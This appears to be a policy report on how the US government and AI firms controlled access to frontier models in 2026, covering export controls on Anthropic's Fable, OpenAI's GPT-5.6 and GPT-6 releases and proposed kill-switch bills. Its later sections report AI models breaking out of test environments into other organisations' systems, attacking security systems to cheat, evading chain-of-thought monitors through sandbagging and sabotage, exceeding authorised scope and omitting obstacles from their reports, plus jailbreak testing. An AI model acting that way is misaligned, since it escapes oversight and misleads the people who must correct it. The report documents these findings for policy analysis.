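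### A doubtful use of export law

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose a licence requirement through a private letter to one company, without public consultation, and has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

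The power over military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered all foreigners. A bigger problem is that using a model may not be an export at all, since the weights stay where they are. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

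The government might respond that rivals can distil a model by training their own on its answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, the versions that computers run, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make a compiled program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

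Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks. Some of Fable's answers could then be controlled technology even if the model itself is not. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot block them reliably. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters can.

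A commentary by the Centre Law Group defends acting first and settling the technical merits later. That is sensible in an emergency, when a mistaken delay could do permanent harm, but it justifies the first few days better than all eighteen.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department lifted it a week later, which probably removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the question. The weakness of the government's legal case gave Anthropic little practical protection, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually obey immediately and argue later. By the time a judge could rule, its rivals may have taken its customers.

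### Missing reasons and the suspicion of revenge

The public learned the text of the order only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security measure or a continuation of the February dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the department had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company.

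Several facts count against revenge as the main motive. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and would lose money if the company did badly. The Commerce Department ended the order in less than three weeks, while the Defense Department's designation remained in force. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 on June 26. But Judge Lin later found retaliation in the February case, so the suspicion of revenge was not unreasonable. The administration could have reduced it by publishing its evidence.

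In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to state its standards and legal authority, name the officials responsible and give companies a way to appeal. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June and that the government must be able to act quickly, but they objected to an unpredictable process. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell what kind of bypass would get their own newest models taken offline, so the safest course was to ask officials informally before each release. Such informal checks give the government more control than the voluntary executive order describes.

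### What customers and allies lost

The order did modest immediate damage to most customers. They lost a model they had used for three days and could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to redirect requests and check the replacement. Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, so demand recovered quickly, if it fell at all.

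Security teams using Mythos 5 lost more, because they had no Claude model with fewer restrictions to fall back on. American teams on the approved list waited two weeks, while foreign teams could not know how long they would wait or whether the US government would approve them at all. The Congressional Research Service reports that the shutdown renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology.

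The senators thought Chinese developers would benefit, and pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and the rise does not show that customers switched. The senators also cite a later incident that is better evidence of the effects of tighter filters. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help.

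### How much power a state has over a released model

The shutdown took only hours. One company served every copy of the model that its customers used, so officials didn't need to seize a data centre or persuade a court. They could not have shut down an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 this way, so an order like Lutnick's keeps the newest abilities from civilians only until open models catch up.

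Lutnick wanted the order to exclude foreigners, but it also cut off American companies, whose complaints added to the pressure to settle. Anthropic has since begun checking the identity of people who apply for its restricted cyber tools. If developers extend such checks to ordinary users, a future government could exclude foreigners without cutting off its own voters and businesses, and could then keep the restriction in place much longer.

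A government would have stronger reasons to resist those complaints if the capability were decisive. Cutting off customers would also leave the capability with the developer's own staff and whichever organisations the government approved, a small group of the kind Davidson and colleagues feared. The June order did not limit what such a group could do with the models.

The government found it much easier to stop Anthropic from serving civilians than to make it serve the military on the military's terms. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening, but after months of threats, a federal ban and two lawsuits, it still had not agreed to the two uses it had ruled out.

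## GPT-5.6 and the White House's part in choosing users

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them to only about 20 partners, after the Trump administration asked it to start with a small group. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations return to Mythos 5 the same day. Officials had needed a legal order to take Anthropic's models away from customers, but a request was enough to limit OpenAI's release of models the public had never had.

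### The order behind the request

Press reports linked the preview to Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on June 2. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the June order a scaled-back version of that draft, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

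The order's full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to do any of the following:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
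- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners"
- work with officials to select those partners

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. A developer could show the government a model for a month, spend the next half a year serving only partners it had chosen with officials, and still comply with the order.

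Another part of the order favours wider access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had mostly left out small defenders like these.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but says it sets up substantial machinery. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

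The tests and the framework were still unfinished on June 26, and agencies had until August 1 to design them, so the order cannot have required OpenAI to limit its release. Officials were asking for something the order only invited companies to offer, before anyone had settled the terms.

### Twenty partners and thirteen days

Accounts differ on how much officials had to do with choosing the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) reports that the government had approved each partner individually. If officials could reject partners, they shared control of the model with OpenAI. OpenAI had not named any partners when the preview began, according to AsiaOne's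 *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what the chosen firms had in common.

GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on an exploitation benchmark while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", a danger threshold in its safety rules. Anthropic had given its chosen defenders access to a comparable model in April, but the public had not had one quite like this before.

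The restriction also covered the two cheaper models. OpenAI said that one of them, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and cost half as much, so customers who wanted Terra for ordinary office work were mostly waiting for a lower price. Officials may still have had a reason to include it, since its hacking ability also improved when it had more time to reason.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but its point about defenders is a good one, since 20 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that need to repair their software. OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing the models in phases, which was that tests cannot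 capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It might have begun with a limited group even if nobody had asked, though probably a larger one that it chose itself.

The public release began on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview. Quartz (2026) reported that between those dates the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part.

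It is hard to tell from this description whether OpenAI changed the model, changed its filters or merely convinced the officials that both were good enough. OpenAI did much of the safety work before the preview. It spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. It planned to use the preview to continue testing with human experts and find where the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

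### Did officials keep choosing?

In July, about a week after the public release, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials were choosing the users of new models. One of CNBC's sources expected that future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. The government would then decide which partners get access, the central decision in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for cyber defenders. A White House official disputed this account, telling CNBC that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases.

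These accounts are hard to reconcile, because the scope of a release surely includes who gets the model. But the official may have been describing the law, and CNBC's sources may have been describing the practice. Anthropic had just lost its best public model for more than two weeks, and any company that had watched this would be inclined to treat a suggestion from the same officials as an instruction. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) later repeated the claim that partner lists now needed approval, but it relied on CNBC's sources, so it does not independently confirm the story.

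Later events suggest a narrower role for the government than CNBC's sources expected. When Anthropic reorganised its cyber access in October, its published conditions required a joint review with the government only for the highest of three levels.

The person who described the approval of partners linked it to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration launched Gold Eagle on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury, the Defense Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA run it with companies that volunteer. It addresses the overlapping reports that software maintainers receive when many organisations scan the same software with AI.

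Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans what, checks which flaws are real, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute the repairs. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank flaws.

Neither the launch statement nor the order's section on the clearinghouse mentions approving a model's users. The order covers trusted partners in a separate section. Still, an office that divides up scanning work has a practical interest in who has the best scanner, and it could easily start recommending users. Gold Eagle might also let officials see flaws before anyone has fixed them. Trump told the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting it up, and the NSA may sometimes prefer to exploit a flaw rather than have it fixed.

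### Voluntary promises and the threat of export controls

An administration official later told CBS News that the framework for testing new models was final. In October the Cato Institute listed a White House evaluation framework among the year's new rules for the industry. Cato complained that the government claimed to have avoided a vetting regime while keeping informal ways to stop a release. The public can do little to check this, because the tests used to decide which models are covered are classified.

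On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page document. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

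The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

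None of these promises concerns who may use a model. They apply during training, when nobody outside the company has access, so an auditor could in principle find a problem in a system the public never sees. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promises. But it finds the accord does not specify when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

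Emil Michael partly answered that question in an October interview with The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, where he handles relations with the AI companies. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) gives Michael's version of the June events, in which Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

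This makes the voluntary arrangements look less voluntary. Michael's example involved a possible security problem, and he promised urgency only if there was "a real issue". But if the government punishes developers for not cooperating, it could withhold a model because its developer refused a request, even if the model is no more dangerous than its competitors. Michael cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent, though the government had largely abandoned them in 2000.

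The encryption findings announced in December show that companies were still cooperating with the government. Even without a threat, the companies had good reasons to report the findings privately, since publishing them too early could have helped attackers.

### Sacks and the race with China

The GPT-5.6 preview divided people who had mostly agreed that the government should leave AI companies alone. Sacks, who still co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the race with China by supporting innovation. He added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its strong Kimi K3 model in July, he warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

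Sacks blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei for alarming Washington by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, but conceded that there was "some truth" in the description. He objected to the harm restriction would do. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, similarly told Axios that AI has improved so quickly partly because companies keep overtaking one another, and that a government that delays each release could slow this progress.

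Such a delay mainly affects the competition to sell AI. While customers waited for GPT-5.6, OpenAI could still use the model for its own research, and Chinese companies could not easily train their models on its answers. The 13 days were about a tenth of the four-month lead that Mozilla later estimated for closed American models. If every release took 13 days longer, American customers would get each model 13 days later, but the delays would not add up.

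The delays would do more harm if they made it harder to raise money. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the government's involvement was "hugely bearish" for investors. With lower valuations, AI companies can buy less computing power, which also slows the race to build better AI. Customers might also switch to Chinese models during a delay and stay with them. Two weeks seems too short for many customers to switch, but several months might be long enough.

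The argument for delay is that a release is hard to reverse. Once a model is public, thousands of people, as well as foreign intelligence services, can look for ways around its safeguards. A few weeks' delay lets officials run classified tests that the developer cannot, and gives defenders a head start on repairs. Some people in the industry accept this. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, told Axios that the government's involvement was very important as long as it balanced safety against broad access.

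This argument holds only if attackers have nothing as good. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, holding back GPT-5.6 denied American defenders a tool that attackers could get elsewhere, and Sacks had the stronger case.

Delaying the release of a decisive capability would probably do less commercial harm and give more protection than delaying GPT-5.6 did. The developer of a model that far ahead of its rivals would lose few customers to them during the delay, and attackers would have no substitute. The same officials who released GPT-5.6 after 13 days could therefore reasonably hold back a much stronger model for far longer.

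### What the proposed laws would let the state withhold

Several bills would give the government legal power to stop a model, instead of relying on requests and letters. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. CNA reported that in September a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models, which appears to be the draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Congress then left for its pre-election break, and by late October the Senate proposal had not moved forward.

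Anthropic's draft would give the government much less freedom. The News International reports that, to be suspended, a model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators from a Commerce Department register could examine the companies and be paid by them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

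| Measure | Who decides | What the state could withhold, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer, with advice from officials | Nothing by force. By agreement, a new model from everyone except chosen partners |
| Export controls, as used in June | The Commerce Secretary | A model from all foreigners, and in practice from every customer |
| Joint Commitment | The companies | Nothing |
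| FRONTIER Act | The government | Deployment of a dangerous model, from all its users |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Officials | A model already in use, from all its users |
| Senate draft | The government, though a company could challenge it in court | The release of an unsafe model, from everyone waiting for it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, from everyone |

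The Senate draft and Anthropic's differ mainly in who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could act first, and the company would probably lose sales while it fought the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge agreed to suspend it. That would protect a company from a mistaken order like the one Anthropic believes it received in June, but a dangerous model could do harm during the case unless the judge acted very quickly.

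Anthropic's thresholds are high, and the company would be subject to the law it drafted. Officials would also find it hard to prove an imminent threat from a model that nobody outside the developer had used. In a letter to California's governor on October 15, Anthropic proposed a looser standard, under which the government could ask a court to block any model posing a "serious risk". In the same letter, it opposed requiring kill switches that shut down an entire model and preferred disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

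The June finding against Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met the draft's threshold if, as Anthropic maintains, it revealed only minor, known flaws. GPT-5.6 would probably not have met it either. But the draft might not have prevented the GPT-5.6 preview, because OpenAI limited access at the government's request, not under a suspension. The draft would make such requests safer to refuse, because it would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and so remove much of the threat behind them.

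A law that stops only the "deployment" of a decisive capability might do little to limit its developer. Unless "deployment" covers internal use, as Stix and colleagues hoped it would, the company could keep using a model that the government had taken away from everyone else. Anthropic's draft does mention internal use, but it is designed to prevent disasters and does not address a capability that is valuable because only one side has it. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could settle a contest between states without posing an imminent threat of the kind the draft describes. A government that wanted to keep such a model from foreign rivals would have to find another legal basis or ask the developer to withhold it.

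All the bills deal with whether a model may be released or used. As reported, none sets rules for choosing the first 20 customers.

### Who gains when the rules are unwritten

Trahan complained in June that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her bill would let the government halt a model, so she was evidently objecting more to the lack of rules than to the power itself.

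The Cato Institute fears that this discretion invites cronyism, because the executive doesn't have to publish its reasons and companies can't appeal. A president could use a supposed security risk to punish a company whose model he considers "too woke". The same discretion can also reward companies, as when the firms on OpenAI's list got 13 days to build products with GPT-5.6 before their competitors could start. Large developers also have an advantage over small ones, because they can afford to send engineers to Washington whenever officials have questions.

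The government may also acquire a financial interest in its decisions. According to Quartz, Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a government stake. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from approving OpenAI's models quickly and delaying competitors' models.

There is no public evidence that officials chose OpenAI's partners for political reasons. Informal decisions also have some advantages. OpenAI got its answer in less than two weeks, while writing a formal regulation can take many months. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that companies might try to game published tests.

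But informal decisions can become rules. Hoefer describes how each enforcement decision sets a precedent, until the precedents together work like a regulation that nobody outside government had a chance to comment on. The administration could reduce the suspicion of favouritism without slowing down the reviews by publishing the names of the firms it approved and refused, along with its reasons, once a preview is over.

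## GPT-6 Astra and the models kept inside the laboratories

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, on September 3, 2026. The model had gone through the White House's voluntary review, and Sam Altman told reporters that officials had requested no changes to its safeguards, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. The limits on Astra therefore appear to have been OpenAI's own choice. Two days before the launch, the company had rated the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules, but it still planned to sell Astra to ordinary paying customers within days.

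### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short because it did not assemble a complete exploit by itself in OpenAI's browser tests.

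In tests led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

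A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards but does not forbid a release, and OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough. They must cover misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model, and the latter are as much a danger inside the company as outside it. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The company then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until August 28.

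Concern about unauthorised actions also shaped the public product. When Astra uses tools, monitoring software checks its reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to approve the next step, while a task sent through the programming interface ends. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt innocent work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses a significant amount of computing power, which suggests that the company does not fully trust the model.

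In one set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written chain of thought, the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Astra might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence from its perfect score.

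### Who could use Astra's hacking ability

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version helps with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. When OpenAI tested the refusals with jailbreaks, Astra turned down 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try more than once, however, and if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. The attempts are not actually independent, and OpenAI also has separate filters, closes abusive accounts and makes the model stricter with users it considers risky.

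Approved security teams can get more through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI split the programme into two tiers in August, days after delaying Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters around the model, and Daybreak Red as access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for security work. Members of both tiers must verify their identity, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring.

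OpenAI compared the tiers on requests to chain exploits, get past logins and gain higher privileges on a system, and Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports the results.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

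Blue members gained almost nothing for this kind of work. Removing the filters left in place the refusals OpenAI trained into the model, which presumably did most of the blocking. OpenAI recommends Blue for tasks such as analysing malware and checking repairs, where the difference may be larger.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organisations in Daybreak got it first, and ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reported that this short wait annoyed customers and that Altman apologised. Access to the hacking functions widened more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that the version for Daybreak customers allowed common defensive tasks and that only certain partners got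 the most advanced abilities. OpenAI planned to extend advanced work to Daybreak Blue later.

On November 5 OpenAI gave some Daybreak Red customers a stronger specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. It outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. By then thousands of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offered defenders $1bn in credits. This is large-scale vetted access, similar to Anthropic's. Some researchers still complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers could strip the guardrails from open-weight models.

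### Google's two-week restrictions

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and at first restricted access to it, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that compiled its dates from the companies' pages, gives October 13 as the release date. The gap was 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6. Google charged an introductory $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. On November 18, seven weeks after announcing Argon, Google replaced it with a newer model, Neon, in the Gemini app for paying subscribers.

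Google handled Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, in much the same way. It gave cyber defenders a preview in late October and made the model generally available on November 10. Outside testers can find problems with a model or its safeguards in two weeks, but defenders need much longer to repair the flaws the model finds. Anthropic's partners had still not fixed most of theirs after several months. Google's restrictions therefore look more like a last round of testing than a serious attempt to give defenders a head start, though there is little public evidence of its reasons.

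### One Astra shelved, the next one sold

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the model because Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the decision came just before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference.

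This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company withholding a finished model because of how it behaved. Vetting customers would not have solved the problem, since a model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous for honest users too. OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation, so it objected to one model, not the whole series.

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the Critical level. On the V8 flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). Sol did so in 50.5%. So within eleven weeks, OpenAI was selling a model that outperformed its first Critical model on this test, at a fifth of the price. Neither new model was close to decisive, since no model could attack a fully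 protected target and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

The new models were better and cheaper for ordinary customers, but worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and both were less resistant to jailbreaks. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI responded by making both models refuse more, and planned to give looser cyber settings only to the smaller group in Daybreak Red. The company admitted that this made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, so many defenders got less help.

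OpenAI justified the release partly by its finding that the new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Comparing a model only with the previous version can hide risk that builds up over several releases, as with the full GPT-2. thezvi adds that newer models are harder to test and attempt harder work, so an unchanged score may mean that safety is falling behind.

### Publishing the results and keeping the system

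A company can also keep a model to itself and publish what the model produces. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

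Outsiders can check such work without access to the model, especially if the proof is in Lean, a formal language with a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the proof contains no extra assumptions, but this is far easier than checking a long argument by hand.

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. On November 21 thezvi still called the Riemann proof "claimed", but three days later Exame (2026) reported that the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, said they had formally verified it. Formal verification is strong evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe to release.

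This option appeals to the controller because few criminals can use a theorem, and rivals can learn much less from several hundred finished papers than from millions of answers to their own questions. The company also needs computing power only for the problems it picks. The public gets something valuable, but mathematicians elsewhere, hospitals and small firms can't ask the model about their own problems.

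It also works unusually well in mathematics. If a company published its model's economic forecast or its advice on a treaty, readers would have to take the company's word that it was good or wait to see what happened. A new drug is in between, because doctors can test it, but slowly.

Some results are themselves dangerous, such as the weaknesses in encryption that AI companies reported privately to the US government. The value of a decisive capability may lie mostly in results like these. A controller could publish theorems for years while using the same model to read a rival's messages. Publishing the theorems would at least show outsiders that a very capable system existed, whereas GCHQ kept its work on public-key encryption secret.

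### The debate inside the companies

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources described debates over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the control problems were fixable, while others were not convinced and wanted training to stop.

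The sources are anonymous, and some work outside the two companies, so readers can't tell how many employees hold each view or how senior they are. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. As Exame points out, neither company has announced that it will keep its whole next generation of models in-house. But published evidence supports parts of the account. The mathematical results show that the internal models are very strong, and OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra could evade its monitors, though mostly when testers told it to try.

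Internal deployment and a halt to training would look the same to customers, who would get no new model either way. But the two would affect safety very differently, because a company that deploys a model internally still uses it. An employee who mainly fears a loss of control should therefore prefer a halt to training.

Internal-only use would also produce the situation that Apollo Research and *AI 2027* had forecast, though the motive would be caution instead of a wish for advantage. It would carry the same danger of a few people holding too much power.

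Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the point about control and told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both replies leave the companies free to decide case by case. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first, and neither reply gives outsiders a way to prevent that.

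One compromise under discussion would keep the most capable models inside the laboratories and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Civilians would then get some of the benefit without using the model directly, as customers of Anthropic's Claude Security already do.

### Pachocki's common limits

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on development itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked the leading developers to agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they could better understand and monitor their models. The condition for going further could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

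He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, developers run the model on text it has not trained on and record the probability *p* it gives to each actual next token. The log-perplexity over *N* tokens is −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*, so better models score lower. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The table converts OpenAI's published scores into typical probabilities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

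| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects more new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

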